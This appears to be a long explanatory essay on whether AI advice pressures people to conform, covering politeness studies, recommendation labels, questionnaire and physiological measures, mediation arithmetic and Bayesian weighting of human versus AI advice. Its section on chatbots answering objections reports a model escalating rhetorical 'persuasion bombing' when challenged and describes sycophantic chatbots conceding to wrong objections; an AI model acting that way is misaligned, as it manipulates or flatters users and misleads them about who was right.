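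Chatbots might revive the effect. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that we should still expect people to treat chatbots socially because they are new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. In a December 2024 survey cited in TechRadar's *I stopped saying thanks to ChatGPT*, 71 percent of British respondents and 67 percent of Americans said they were polite to AI.

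People may become less polite to a conversational AI as they keep working with it. In *Mind your manners*, Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025) had 1,684 people complete successive text-based tasks with a conversational AI and measured politeness in their wording. Politeness declined over time, apart from a temporary rise at the start of the second task, and it declined faster than in a comparison set of conversations between humans. People stayed polite longer when the AI had a human-like picture.

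Polite wording is also different from deference. A user who writes "please correct this, the total is wrong" is both courteous and firm. The students in the politeness experiments gave up very little by adding a point to a rating, whereas a worker who labels a bicycle as a boat has to give an answer she knows is false.

Politeness also can't explain the most distinctive result in Liel and Zalmanson's research, that workers followed an AI more than they followed humans who gave identical advice. If people were only treating machines with the courtesy they show one another, they should defer to a machine at most as much as to a person. They often seem to show machines less courtesy. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to please or appease an interviewer they thought was human than one they thought was a computer. *It's only a computer (2014)* hypothesized that people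 would worry less about impressing a virtual interviewer and would therefore disclose more. Politeness could make disagreeing with a chatbot a little uncomfortable, but something else has to explain why workers followed the AI more than human advisers.

### Recommendations as signs of what others approve

Software could also put pressure on people by showing them what others do or approve of. A "most read" label on a news article, for example, shows that many readers chose it. Researchers call a belief about what others commonly do a descriptive norm, and a belief about what others approve of an injunctive norm. A worker who sees an AI's label might infer that most of her colleagues accept such labels or that her manager wants her to. She could then feel pressure to accept the label because she imagines these people would disapprove if she didn't, even if she doesn't think the software would.

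Geber and Stahel (2026), in *Recommended to you*, tested whether recommendations change people's beliefs about norms. They showed 1,021 social media users in Switzerland a post about digital immortality, the idea of using chatbots or avatars to interact with someone who has died. The post was labeled "recommended by online friend", "algorithmically recommended" or "algorithmically recommended because most read", or carried no recommendation. Half of the versions favored digital immortality and half opposed it.

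Participants then judged how many people in their own circle, and how many social media users in general, discussed the subject or thought it important to discuss. They answered similar questions about taking action, such as considering a digital replica for themselves. Geber and Stahel expected a friend's recommendation to have the strongest effect on beliefs about the participant's own circle, and the "most read" label on beliefs about social media users. None of the labels had a detectable effect on either. People who valued algorithms more were no more responsive to the algorithmic labels.

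In the experiment, neither an algorithm's recommendation nor a friend's changed perceived norms. This is evidence against the idea that a recommendation automatically creates a sense of what others approve. It is weaker evidence that algorithms in particular lack this power, because the experiment cannot show that software has less influence on perceived norms than friends do.

Many participants also seem to have barely noticed the labels. Asked afterwards to rate statements about the post on a scale from 1 to 7, those who had seen a friend's recommendation gave an average of 3.03 to the statement that social contacts had recommended it and 2.95 to the statement that an algorithm had. Participants in the other groups gave the statement about social contacts only about 2, and Geber and Stahel concluded that the labels had worked because the groups differed in the expected direction. But a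 label that people hardly remember is unlikely to change their picture of society.

Geber and Stahel note that participants in their study saw only one post, on an imaginary platform, and that most seemed to know or care little about its subject. Beliefs about norms may take many encounters to form. A content moderator who sees hundreds of recommendations a day may come to regard accepting them as normal if her colleagues accept nearly all of them.

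Participants who thought their own circle discussed digital immortality, or approved of discussing it, were nevertheless more likely to plan to discuss it themselves. The link was weaker for the perceived norms of social media users in general. Participants reported norms and plans in the same survey, so some may simply have assumed that their friends shared their interests. But if close contacts matter most at work too, a recommendation should put more pressure on an employee when she takes it as a sign of what her own team expects than when she thinks only that many strangers would agree with it.

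Knowing that others use an algorithm can even reduce its authority. In a student thesis, Mols gave groups of people different background information about an algorithm and had them accept or reject its advice. Among the 212 respondents analyzed, those told about other people's use of the algorithm granted it less authority, the opposite of what Mols had predicted. Information about the developers' qualifications had no direct effect. Mols suggests that background information may change how people see the task or the quality of the algorithm, so the result does not rule out social influence. But it is unsafe to assume that telling people others use an algorithm will increase its authority.

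Den Hond and Vesa (2025) make a more ambitious argument in *Mirror, mirror on the screen*, an essay about recommendation systems. They propose that people can experience these systems as sublime, a term philosophers use for things so vast or powerful that they inspire awe and unease. In their view, this gives recommendations normative force. The recommendations appeal to people's hopes and fears and seem to reveal who they are or might become. A person follows a recommendation meant for "people like you" because she recognizes herself in it or wants to.

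This could explain how advice might feel binding without a boss or an audience, and it fits Deutsch and Gerard's view that people can conform to their own expectations. It applies most naturally to recommendations about taste, health or careers, and less so to a suggestion that a bicycle is a boat, which is unlikely to teach a worker anything about herself. Den Hond and Vesa also argue that recommendations can be epistemically corrupt (roughly, misleading), and that noticing this can feel uncanny and end the awe. If so, obvious mistakes should free people from the system's influence. But a theory of algorithmic conformity has to explain why people sometimes went along with obvious mistakes, and awe seems an unlikely reason.

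### When a chatbot answers an objection

When a user disagrees with a chatbot, its reply can make it harder or easier for them to keep disagreeing. This source of pressure can hardly explain the image-classification results, because the label beside a photograph stays the same when a worker disagrees with it.

MIT Sloan describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used OpenAI's GPT-4 to analyze a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, about 60 per person, and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies. In many exchanges, the consultants asked the model to clarify or justify its suggestions.

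*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that when consultants challenged the model's analysis, it intensified its arguments with appeals to credibility, logic and emotion instead of reconsidering. The researchers called this "persuasion bombing". (Stackpole reports 244 consultants, so the 72 may be a smaller group within the same study.) MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model sometimes flooded users with unrequested data and analyses.

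A consultant might think one brand's growth figure is wrong and tell the chatbot so in one sentence. The chatbot replies by thanking her for her careful reading, defending the figure and adding three tables. To keep her view, she has to find the flaw in the tables or reject them without finding one. She may give in because the tables convince her, which would be informational influence, or because she has no time to check them. The pressure is normative only if she still thinks the figure is wrong but feels stubborn or rude for continuing to argue.

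Persuasion bombing makes disagreeing harder, but much of the added difficulty may be effort. A long reply also gives the consultant more to answer if her manager later asks why she rejected the advice. Researchers could isolate the effect of being contradicted by showing everyone the same three tables. One group would see them with the chatbot's first answer, and the other only after objecting. If the second group gave in more often while privately keeping their original view, being contradicted would have had an effect beyond the content of the reply.

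Stephen Downes criticizes the study for using a model from 2023 and doubts that the business problem had a correct answer. He also argues that a model asked to validate its answer will naturally defend it, as people do. On this view, the consultants got what they asked for, and those who changed their minds may have had good reason to. The study is better evidence that a chatbot can keep arguing than that its arguments make people abandon judgments they know to be sound.

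Chatbots can also back down as soon as a user objects, even when their first answer was right. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users sycophancy. It makes disagreeing easy, because the user needs no argument and may receive an apology. But if a chatbot concedes to good and bad objections alike, the user can't tell from its concession who was right. An employee who wrongly corrects an accurate figure can become more confident in her mistake.

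A chatbot's readiness to concede does not help a user who never objects. Her discomfort about objecting depends on the reply she expects, and she may expect an argument from a system that would have agreed at once. Experience could change this expectation. People who work with a chatbot that gives way easily should become less reluctant to contradict it, while those who work with one that argues may learn to object only on matters they care about.

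## Measuring the discomfort and linking it to decisions

Suppose a warehouse employee is sure she counted 48 boxes but writes down 50 because her scanner shows 50. A colleague who miscounted, or who never counted at all, could make the same entry. To show that discomfort explains her entry, researchers have to find out whether she felt any and then, which is harder, whether she would have written 48 without it.

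### Three feelings that are easy to confuse

The employee could feel uncomfortable about her count of 48 for several reasons. She may be uneasy about contradicting the company's official count, she may doubt that she counted properly, or she may fear the consequences of being wrong, such as a customer receiving two boxes too few. Only the first is normative pressure, but she could truthfully answer yes to "Did you feel uncomfortable?" in all three cases.

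One way to identify the feeling is to ask what would make it go away. A careful recount would remove her doubt but not her unease at dissent. It might even make the unease worse, because she could no longer tell herself that the scanner was probably right. Learning that nobody will use the figure would remove most of her fear of a costly mistake. Her unease at dissent should fade if her manager tells her that nobody minds when staff correct the scanner.

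A useful questionnaire would therefore ask how sure she is of her own count, how much harm a mistake would do, and how uncomfortable it would be to enter a different number from the scanner's even if she knew hers was right. The words "even if" matter most because she has to set her doubts aside to answer, and people may not do this very well. *ERP correlates of social conformity in a line judgment task*, a study of brain waves during a task like Asch's, describes normative and informational motives as closely related and hard to separate, both in theory and in experiments.

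### Asking people how they felt

Liel and Zalmanson measured normative pressure as discomfort at disagreeing with the AI, which is much closer to the relevant feeling than general mood. However, workers who accepted every wrong suggestion never disagreed with the AI, so they can only report how uncomfortable they expect disagreeing to be. Workers who rejected the suggestions can report how uncomfortable it was. If disagreeing is less unpleasant than people expect, those who conformed will report more discomfort even if both groups would have felt the same when disagreeing.

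Several questions usually give a steadier measurement than one, because a worker who misreads one item may answer the others properly. *Would I regret being different? (2025)* used several five-point items to measure regret, a related feeling. Participants imagined being an employee in a short story who did or did not use AI for a task, and whose superior or colleagues had set a norm about using it. They then rated the employee's regret. Their answers to the items were largely correlated, as expected if the items measure one thing. Participants reported more regret when the employee had used AI. So a worker can feel uncomfortable about relying on a machine as well as about contradicting one, and a question that mentions only "discomfort with the AI" would not distinguish the two.

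The timing of the question also matters. University at Buffalo's *Study shows standing up for beliefs in face of group opposition* (2016) explains that questions during the experience can disrupt it, while questions afterwards depend on people recalling their feelings accurately. An image-labeling worker who has to rate her discomfort after every picture will soon guess what the study is about.

General questionnaires don't reveal a study's purpose, but they can miss the discomfort entirely. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 Russian participants a series of moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some participants answered without hearing other answers. Others first heard answers from a unanimous group of six confederates on a video call, a supposed AI that gave no reasons, or a supposed AI that did. On the critical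 trials, the group or AI chose answers that most people in the participants' culture would reject. Participants conformed about equally to the group and to the AI that gave reasons, and less to the AI that gave none.

Before and after the dilemmas, participants rated how strongly they felt various positive and negative emotions. Their mood worsened by about the same amount in every condition, including the one in which nobody contradicted them, so the dilemmas themselves probably upset people. The three groups exposed to other answers also rated their mental workload after the task, and their ratings did not differ detectably.

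In interviews, some people who had faced the human majority described anxiety, tension and a fear of judgment, while a participant who had heard the AI's bare answers asked, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." Venerina and colleagues used the interviews as illustrations and did not analyze them systematically, so these remarks may not represent each group. But participants who faced a human majority also often wrote privately that they disagreed with what they had just said aloud, which suggests that they did feel pressure and that the mood questionnaire was not sensitive enough to detect it. Finding no effect on such a questionnaire is therefore poor evidence that people felt no pressure from an AI.

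### Fear of seeming to accuse an adviser

Research on conflicts of interest offers a more precise survey question. A patient may hesitate to turn down her doctor's recommendation because refusing could look like an accusation of bias. Researchers call this worry insinuation anxiety. They measured it by asking people how much they agreed that they worried the doctor would take a refusal to mean they thought he was biased.

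In one experiment, 112 people imagined being a patient and listened to a recording of a doctor recommending a clinical trial. Those who also heard the doctor say he would receive a referral fee trusted him less than the others did (3.68 versus 4.02 on a five-point scale) and felt more insinuation anxiety (3.13 versus 2.41, also on a five-point scale). The two groups were about equally willing to follow his advice, perhaps because the effects of lower trust and greater anxiety canceled out.

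Trust fell while anxiety rose, which is useful because anxiety should have fallen too if the question had measured only respect for the doctor's knowledge. A similar result for AI would be persuasive. Researchers would need to find something that makes people think a system is less accurate but feel worse about contradicting it, such as learning that their manager built it and that it performs poorly.

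The same researchers also tested real decisions on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island. An adviser offered passengers who had completed a survey a choice between $5 in cash and a lottery worth $4.72 on average, and recommended the lottery. Of those who heard only the recommendation, 20 percent chose the lottery. When he disclosed beforehand that he would get a small bonus if they chose it, 42 percent did. Insinuation anxiety was only slightly higher after this disclosure, and the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Answers to a broader question about whether turning down the advice was, or would have been, uncomfortable did not differ detectably. Compliance roughly doubled while the discomfort ratings hardly changed, so either something else caused much of the change or the questions measured discomfort poorly.

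Insinuation anxiety, the worry that rejecting advice will signal distrust of the adviser, requires an adviser who could take offense. An employee who overrides a warehouse scanner can't offend the scanner, but she may still worry that her manager will think she distrusts the system the manager bought. A questionnaire should ask about the manager and the software separately, because a general question about discomfort at disagreeing with the AI would not show which one bothered her.

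### What the body can reveal

Bodily measures let researchers observe a reaction as it happens without asking about it, but the simplest ones are too general to identify discomfort. Skin conductance, for example, increases when a person sweats. *Perceiving blocks of emotional pictures and sounds*, drawing on many earlier studies, explains that it rises with arousal whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. A worker who enjoys catching the AI in a mistake could therefore produce the same reading as one who dreads correcting it.

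Two measures of the same experience can also disagree. Iffland, Sansen and colleagues (2014), in *Rapid heartbeat, but dry palms*, had 50 people play a virtual ball-tossing game in which the other players either included or excluded them. Exclusion raised heart rate but did not affect skin conductance, which was elevated in both groups. A researcher who recorded only skin conductance might have concluded that exclusion caused no bodily reaction.

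Seery, Gabriel and colleagues (2016), in *Alone against the group*, used a more specific cardiovascular pattern. When people think a situation demands more than they can handle, a state psychologists call threat, their blood vessels resist blood flow more and their hearts pump less blood. When they feel equal to the demands, a state called challenge, the pattern reverses. The researchers asked people to express a political opinion to a group that either agreed or disagreed with them, and gave each person the goal of either fitting in or showing individuality.

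When facing a group that disagreed with them, people who wanted to fit in showed cardiovascular signs of threat, while those who wanted to assert their individuality showed a pattern consistent with challenge. Disagreement from the group increased conformity under both goals. The goal therefore changed people's bodily state but had no detectable effect on how much they conformed, the opposite of what a simple discomfort theory predicts. People with the individuality goal may have moved toward the group because they found its opinion informative, and cardiovascular measures may not detect mild awkwardness. Still, the result is a reason not to infer people's feelings from their behavior. Seery and colleagues concluded that conformity can mask a range of internal states.

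*Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity* (Mauter and Liljeholm, 2026) looked for conformity without any emotional trace. In two online studies with 359 people in total, groups of three chose between abstract shapes for money. After each choice, players saw what the others had picked and what both shapes had paid. Players were more likely to stay with a shape that had just lost them money if the other two had also chosen it.

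The researchers tested for feelings indirectly. One background color always appeared when all three players agreed, and another when the player stood alone. If agreeing felt good or standing alone felt bad, players should have come to like the first color more than the second. Their color ratings changed with winning and losing money, but not with agreement. A model in which players copied one another without finding agreement rewarding fitted their choices best. These players were anonymous strangers who had no shared task and no reason to expect disapproval, so the studies do little to rule out discomfort at work. But they show that people can shift toward others' choices without a measurable change in feeling.

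### Wrong answers from people and from computers

Brain imaging seems to offer a more direct view of the discomfort. One of the earliest imaging studies, *Neurobiological Correlates of Social Conformity and Independence During Mental Rotation* (Berns, Chappelow and colleagues, 2005), is also the most relevant to machines, because it compared wrong answers from people with wrong answers from computers. The task was to judge whether one three-dimensional shape could be rotated to match another. Each of the 33 participants practiced it alongside four actors posing as fellow volunteers, then did it in a brain scanner.

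Before each judgment, the participant usually saw the four others' supposed answers. These were all wrong on a third of the main trials, all right on another third, and hidden by an "X" on the rest. In a separate round, four computers replaced the people, and the participant was told only that the computer used a simple algorithm.

Participants made errors on 13.8 percent of trials when the answers were hidden. Wrong answers from the group raised this by about 27 percentage points, to 41 percent, and wrong answers from the computers raised it by about 18, to 32 percent. Participants rated the group's accuracy at 65.1 percent and the computers' at 61.2 percent, a difference that could easily be chance, so the group's extra influence is hard to attribute to a belief that people were better at the task. Participants had met the group and knew that the others would see their answers.

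Liel and Zalmanson found the reverse: their workers followed an AI more than they followed human advisers. But in the 2005 study, the people were a visible group and the computers had no official role.

People also made many mistakes on the rotation task unaided, so their errors are limited evidence that they knowingly gave wrong answers. Of the 29 participants who answered questions about this afterwards, only one reported being sure of the right answer and going with the group anyway, and only one reported doing so with the computers, though some may not have wanted to admit it. The most common explanation, given by 82.8 percent for the group and 89.7 percent for the computers, was that on some trials they had felt sure of their own answer and thought the others were right too. Many also said that they had sometimes been unsure and followed the others (58.6 percent for the group and 44.8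 percent for the computers).

The evidence for emotion is that the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, was more active when participants went against the group than when they went against the computers. Berns and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of the emotional burden of standing up for one's belief. They called the finding tentative because the active area covered only three of the small cubes into which the scanner divides the brain. They had relaxed their usual minimum size to include it.

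An active amygdala does not prove that a person feels bad. Negative emotions often activate it, but so do human faces, and the group's answers appeared with photographs while the computers' appeared with icons. The researchers did not report the same difference when participants conformed, which is some evidence that faces are not the whole explanation. Activity in other brain regions is also hard to interpret. *Social learning across adolescence* describes research in which disagreeing with a group activated areas that also respond to ordinary, nonsocial errors. Later work found distinct patterns of activity within those areas, so finer analysis can help, but activity in a region alone is weak evidence of a particular feeling.

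*Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity* (Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues, 2022) avoided much of this problem by building the distinction into the task. Sixty people estimated where a dot had appeared, rated their confidence and saw a partner's estimate. On half the trials they could revise their own estimate, and on the other half they watched the partner revise. Some partners moved their estimates a long way toward the participant's, and others hardly changed theirs. All the partners were simulated, but participants believed half were human and half were computers.

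People who were less confident moved further toward the partner's estimate, whether they thought the partner was a person or a computer. With supposed humans, participants also moved further if the partner had just moved toward them, as if returning a favor. The partner's previous move had no detectable effect with supposed computers. In the 20 people who were scanned, activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in changing one's mind, showed the same difference between supposed humans and computers.

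So the researchers could separate low confidence from social obligation without asking about feelings, and the obligation appeared only with people. This counts against the idea that people extend all their social rules to computers. But returning a favor is a specific kind of obligation, and the warehouse employee can owe her scanner nothing and still believe she ought to heed the official count. *More Isn't Always Better (2026)*, a study of advice from several AIs, notes that earlier findings on whether software can create normative pressure are mixed. Some researchers estimate that pressure from behavior alone. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, for example, does so with a model of how heavily people weight advice.

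### The arithmetic of mediation

Even a perfect measure of discomfort would not establish that discomfort influences decisions. Liel and Zalmanson based their finding of partial mediation on a statistical method that estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. A hypothetical experiment illustrates the method.

Suppose workers label photographs and see wrong suggestions. By chance, half of the workers learn that the suggestions come from an AI and half that they come from a person. Let X be 1 for a worker in the AI group and 0 for one in the human group. M is her discomfort at disagreeing, on a scale from 1 to 7, and Y is the share of wrong suggestions she follows. The analysis fits two equations:

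M = i₁ + aX + e₁

Y = i₂ + c′X + bM + e₂

In the first equation, i₁ is the average discomfort in the human group and a is the extra discomfort in the AI group. In the second, b is the difference in conformity associated with one more point of discomfort among workers in the same group. The direct effect, c′, is the part of the AI label's effect that remains after allowing for discomfort. The constant i₂ is the predicted conformity when X and M are both zero, which has no practical meaning here because the discomfort scale starts at 1. The terms e₁ and e₂ stand for all other differences between workers.

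The indirect effect, the part that passes through discomfort, is a multiplied by b. Putting the first equation into the second shows why:

Y = (i₂ + bi₁) + (c′ + ab)X + (be₁ + e₂)

The number in front of X is the total effect of the AI label, c, so c = c′ + ab.

Suppose average discomfort is 2.4 in the human group and 3.0 in the AI group, so a = 0.6. Workers follow 15 percent of the human's wrong suggestions and 25 percent of the AI's, so c = 0.10. If each extra point of discomfort goes with five more percentage points of conformity, b = 0.05. The indirect effect is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, or 30 percent of the total effect, and the direct effect is the remaining 0.07.

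Mediation is partial here because both the indirect and the direct effects are above zero. It would be full if the direct effect were zero. The 30 percent is a share of the ten-point gap between the AI and the human advisers, not of all the wrong answers or of all workers. Discomfort might also help explain why 15 percent followed a human, but this comparison cannot show how much.

The simple sum depends on the equations being linear, but researchers usually analyze yes-or-no outcomes, such as accepting or rejecting a suggestion, with nonlinear models. In *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis*, Imai, Keele and Tingley point out that multiplying a by b does not carry over straightforwardly to these models. They define the indirect effect without reference to any particular equation. For a worker who sees the AI's suggestion, it is how her decision would change if her discomfort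 fell to what she would have felt with a human adviser while everything else about the AI stayed the same. Nobody can observe this change, because she cannot see the AI's label and also feel what she would have felt on seeing the human's, so researchers have to estimate it from other workers.

Their definition also allows the effect of discomfort to differ between groups. If each additional point of discomfort raised conformity by five percentage points under the AI label but only two under the human label, the indirect effects would be 0.03 and 0.012 respectively, and reporting a single figure would hide that difference.

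### When self-doubt looks like social pressure

Because each worker sees a randomly chosen label, any difference between the groups, apart from random variation, must come from the label. This protects the estimates of a and c from confounding, but not the estimate of b, because workers' discomfort is not randomly assigned. Uneasy workers may differ from comfortable ones in other ways that make them conform.

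Suppose that discomfort has no effect on anyone's answers, but half the workers in each group doubt their own perception. In the AI group, the doubters report 4.0 points of discomfort and follow 30 percent of the wrong suggestions, while the others report 2.0 points and follow 20 percent. In the human group, the doubters report 3.4 points and follow 20 percent, while the others report 1.4 points and follow 10 percent. In both groups, two extra points of discomfort go with ten extra percentage points of conformity, so b is again 0.05. Every other figure also matches the earlier example, so the analysis would attribute 30 percent of the AI label's effect to discomfort, even though removing the discomfort would not change any answers.

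Mediation analysis therefore needs an assumption called sequential ignorability. First, after allowing for characteristics the researchers recorded beforehand, no hidden factor may influence both people's group assignment and their discomfort or decisions. Random assignment ensures this. Second, among people in the same group with the same recorded characteristics, discomfort must be as good as randomly assigned, so that no hidden cause affects both discomfort and conformity. The data cannot confirm this, however large the experiment. In *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) proved that the assumption is enough to identify the average indirect effect, but warned that it may be too strong in many applied settings.

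Researchers could partly account for self-doubt by asking workers before the task how much they trust their eyesight and comparing those who gave similar answers. But the doubt that matters most may appear only when a worker sees the AI contradict her. The standard method can adjust only for characteristics that workers had before they saw the label, because doubt that the label creates is one of its effects. Recording that doubt would be informative, but adding it to the equation would not solve the problem.

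Deference to authority could be another hidden cause. *How conformity can lead to polarised social behaviour* reports that people became more generous or more selfish after seeing a computer make extreme choices, but mainly if they were inclined to comply with authority. The researchers concluded that these people were mostly responding to what they thought the experimenter expected. In an image-labeling study, such people might both feel uneasy about disagreeing and accept wrong labels to be good participants. Some of that would be normative pressure, but from the experimenter rather than the AI.

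Another weakness is that workers report their discomfort after making the decision. If they report it to excuse accepting a wrong label, b partly measures the effect of the decision on the reported feeling. Asking before the decision avoids this problem but may change the decision, since the question reminds workers that disagreeing could be uncomfortable.

Noisy ratings, by contrast, make discomfort look less important than it is. If half of the variation in ratings among workers in the same group is random noise, such as careless answers, the estimate of b will shrink by about half. A true indirect effect of 0.03 would then appear as 0.015, or 15 percent of the total effect. When a study reports "partial" mediation, its estimate of discomfort's role may therefore be too high or too low, depending on whether hidden causes or noisy answers bias it more.

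Researchers can at least calculate how strong hidden influences would have to be to overturn their result. Imai and colleagues did so for an experiment with 1,801 unemployed Americans, some of whom attended a job-search workshop. The workshop seemed to reduce depression slightly by raising people's confidence in their ability to look for work. Hidden influences would appear as a correlation between the unexplained parts of the two equations, e₁ and e₂. A correlation of about 0.17 to 0.25 in size would have reduced the estimated effect to zero. Another study's result would have required a correlation of 0.48, so the workshop result was much easier to overturn. The same calculation for AI advice would show how strong the influence of self-doubt would have to be to reduce discomfort's estimated share to zero.

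### Changing the discomfort itself

An experiment could avoid some of these problems by changing how uncomfortable workers feel instead of only recording it, but it is difficult to change nothing else. For example, telling workers that the employer welcomes disagreement should make disagreeing easier, but it also suggests that the AI makes many mistakes. To address this, researchers could tell all workers the AI's true error rate and then tell only half of them that disagreement is welcome. They would also need to check that both halves looked at the pictures for equally long and were equally sure of their answers.

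A subtler method would leave the job's rules alone and change how workers interpret their unease. Everyone would hear a faint hum through headphones while labeling photographs. Half would learn that the hum makes many people slightly tense. When such a worker felt uneasy about rejecting the AI's label, she could blame the hum and reject it anyway. If discomfort drives conformity, these workers should follow fewer wrong suggestions than those who heard nothing about tension. If workers conform because they think the AI sees better than they do, the explanation should make little difference. (A worker might also blame the hum for feeling unsure, so the researchers would still have to measure confidence.)

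A study could vary both whether the advice is labeled as coming from an AI or a human and whether participants receive the explanation for tension. If the explanation reduced conformity to the AI much more than conformity to the human, that would be good evidence that unease contributes to the AI's extra influence.

Randomizing both the AI label and workers' discomfort would still not reveal exactly how much of the label's effect passes through discomfort. Keele, Tingley and colleagues warn in *Causal Mediation Analysis with an Application to a Job Search Intervention* that randomizing both the cause and the variable in between is not enough to identify a causal mechanism, partly because people differ. For example, the AI label might raise discomfort by 1.2 points in half of the workers, who ignore the feeling and label the pictures correctly. The label might cause no discomfort in the other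 half, who would follow ten percentage points more wrong suggestions for every point of discomfort they felt. The averages are again 0.6 and 0.05, and their product is 0.03, but the true indirect effect is zero because the label causes discomfort only in workers whose answers are unaffected by it.

An employer may not need to know exactly how much of the original effect workers' unease explains. If workers who could disregard their unease caught more of the software's mistakes, with no change in how well they saw the pictures, reducing the unease would be worthwhile.

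## Does AI advice exert pressure or only supply information?

Researchers can also look for normative pressure without asking people how they feel. If the warehouse employee treats her scanner's count purely as evidence, she should give it as much weight as its accuracy deserves and report the same number in private as in front of her manager. How much she wants other people to accept her should make no difference. Three studies published in 2026 tested predictions like these and found little sign that AI advice exerts pressure. However, none of them tested an AI that an employer had made part of a job, which is where Liel and Zalmanson say the pressure comes from.

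### Equally accurate doctors and AIs

*Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, by Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues, reports two experiments in which people played an assistant physician. In the first, 60 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk each diagnosed 52 fictional patients, who had either appendicitis or sigmoid diverticulitis, an inflammation in the lower bowel. For each patient, participants saw one symptom and the diagnoses of one to three clinicians, some human and some AI. They then chose a disease and rated their confidence from 50 to 100 percent. They earned a few pence for each correct diagnosis and a few more if their confidence was close to the true probability.

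Zhong and colleagues told participants that every symptom and every clinician pointed to the right disease 66.7 percent of the time, and that each clinician had worked from separate information. Someone who cared only about accuracy would therefore count the signals on each side and ignore their source. If a human's diagnosis swayed participants more than an AI's, something other than its stated accuracy gave it extra weight, which the researchers call normative influence.

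They measured it with a version of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a patient has a disease divided by the probability that they don't. A signal that is right two times in three makes the odds 2 to 1. The odds from independent signals multiply, so their logarithms add. Each signal for appendicitis contributes ln(0.667/0.333) = 0.693 and each signal for diverticulitis contributes −0.693. The researchers then gave each kind of signal a weight:

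log odds of appendicitis = intercept + w₁ × symptom + w₂ × human advice + w₃ × AI advice

A perfectly rational person would have an intercept of zero and a weight of 1 for each of the three signals. A weight above 1 means someone relies on a signal more than its accuracy warrants, and below 1 means less than it warrants. The researchers used participants' confidence ratings to estimate weights of 1.41 for the symptom, 1.00 for human advice and 0.87 for AI advice.

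Suppose the symptom and a human clinician both point to appendicitis, while an AI points to diverticulitis. By Bayes' theorem, the log odds of appendicitis are 0.693 + 0.693 − 0.693 = 0.693, a probability of 67 percent. With the estimated weights, and leaving out the small intercept, the log odds are (1.41 + 1.00 − 0.87) × 0.693 = 1.07, or about 74 percent. If the AI points to appendicitis and the human to diverticulitis, Bayes' theorem still gives 67 percent because the evidence is just as strong, but the log odds with the estimated weights are (1.41 + 0.87 − 1.00) × 0.693 = 0.89, or about 71 percent.

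The table compares the model with what participants did. Each pair of rows describes the same evidence with the human and AI labels swapped. Confidence means confidence in the disease the symptom favored.

| Agreed with the symptom | Disagreed | Bayes' theorem | Weighted model | Actual confidence | Chose the symptom's disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human | Two AIs | 50% | 61% | 59% | 69% |
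| One AI | Two humans | 50% | 55% | 54% | 57% |
| One human | One AI | 67% | 74% | 71% | 87% |
| One AI | One human | 67% | 71% | 67% | 81% |
| Two humans | Nobody | 89% | 91% | 80% | 89% |
| Two AIs | Nobody | 89% | 90% | 81% | 89% |

Across all such comparisons, participants chose the symptom's disease 84 percent of the time when humans supported it and 78 percent when AIs did. The human and AI labels mattered most when the evidence was evenly balanced. They made no difference when nobody disagreed, but many participants were already near the top of the confidence scale in those cases, and the model predicts a gap of only about a point there.

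### Is extra weight a sign of pressure?

Participants gave the most weight to the symptom, although a symptom such as stomach pain exerts no social pressure. They presumably trusted it more because it was their own evidence. Trust could also explain why they gave human advice more weight than AI advice. The average weight of human advice was 1.00, which is what its stated accuracy justified, so the gap arose because participants undervalued AI advice, not because they gave in to the humans.

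Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have thought human advice more accurate despite the instructions, which mentioned accuracy only once. They also note that people may have seen the AIs as a single entity. Two hospital AIs trained on the same records, for example, will probably make the same mistakes, so the second one's agreement adds little. A participant who counted two agreeing AIs as one source would seem, in the model, to give each about half the proper weight. That would be a judgment about evidence, not a sign of feeling less obliged to machines. This explanation cannot apply when one human faces one AI. The gap in that case was six percentage points, the same as overall, but it was too uncertain on its own to rule out chance.

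To support their interpretation, the researchers tested whether people's confidence rose with the strength of the evidence at the same rate for human and AI advice. They concluded that the two kinds of advice had equivalent informational influence, which would leave normative influence to explain the gap. But they had designed the test to rule out only a large difference, and the result barely passed, with plausible values from −0.197 to 0.068 against limits of ±0.204. People could still have found human advice moderately more informative, which would be enough to explain the weights of 1.00 and 0.87.

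Mahmoodi and colleagues handled this problem better in their study, which found that people returned favors to human partners but not to computers. They asked participants to rate each partner's performance. The ratings did not differ detectably between partners who had moved toward the participant's estimates and partners who had hardly moved, so perceived accuracy probably did not explain why the cooperative ones had more influence. It would help to ask participants the same question about the diagnoses. If they said that the human clinicians had been right more often, the extra weight they gave the clinicians' advice would need no social explanation.

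In their other experiment, Zhong and colleagues varied the accuracy of the advice and displayed that accuracy for every patient. Fifty people diagnosed 72 patients, each time seeing three clinicians of one kind and one of the other. A signal's contribution now depended on its accuracy, at 0.20 for a source that was right 55 percent of the time and 0.62 for one that was right 65 percent of the time. The estimated weights were 0.72 for the symptom and 0.30 each for human and AI advice.

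These weights are very low. In one case, three AIs with 65 percent accuracy diagnosed diverticulitis, while a human and the symptom, each with 55 percent accuracy, pointed to appendicitis. Bayes' theorem makes diverticulitis 81 percent likely, but a person using the estimated weights would put the probability at about 59 percent. Participants paid some attention to accuracy, following the majority about 75 percent of the time when its members were more accurate than the lone dissenter and less than a third of the time when its members were less accurate. Whether the majority was human or AI made no detectable difference.

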